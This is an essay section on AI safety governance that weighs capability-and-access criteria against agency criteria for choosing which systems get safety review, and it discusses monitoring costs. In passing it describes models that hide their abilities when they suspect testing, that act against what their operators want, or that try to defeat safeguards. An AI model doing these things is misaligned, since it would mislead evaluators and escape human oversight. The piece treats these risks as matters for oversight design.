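### The case for capability and influence

The alternative is to ask what a system could do and what it can access. This covers harm that requires no agency, such as when a model answers a terrorist's questions about a pathogen. It also lets a reviewer act without first settling the philosophical dispute over whether the system is an agent. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would have government agencies define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with safeguards for each level. It is modeled on the hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories.

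Defenders of the agency scale can reply that the proposal still relies on agency but calls it something else. "Loss of control" is mainly a danger from systems that pursue something their operators don't want, whereas a pathogen in a laboratory doesn't try to get out. Two models could be equally good at hacking, but only one might hack without being asked. A capability test wouldn't distinguish them, and a model that suspects it is being tested may hide what it can do.

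Suppose a reviewer is deciding which of three systems need a safety review: a very large model that only answers chemistry questions, a small model that can make payments without approval, and a news recommender with millions of readers. Only the first would exceed a compute threshold. The second would rank highest on an agency scale. The recommender would stand out only if the reviewer counted how many people it affects. All three could do serious harm, but the reviewer couldn't identify them all with any single measure.

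The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because the list by Chan and colleagues includes some properties that are much easier to establish than others. A reviewer can largely establish directness of impact by checking which tools a system has and which of its actions need a person's approval. Goal-directedness is much harder to establish, as the table's conditional verdicts show. It makes sense to choose systems for review by their capability, access and reach, and to use evidence about goals and planning to decide what the reviewer looks for. For example, a system suspected of planning needs tests in which its likely goals would lead to different actions.

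This order also saves computation. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation it covers. If capable models with tools account for a fifth of a company's computation, monitoring only those models adds about 4% to the total instead of 20%. OpenAI's August rule already follows this order. Capability and access to tools determine which training runs are monitored, and the monitors then look for unauthorized access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards.
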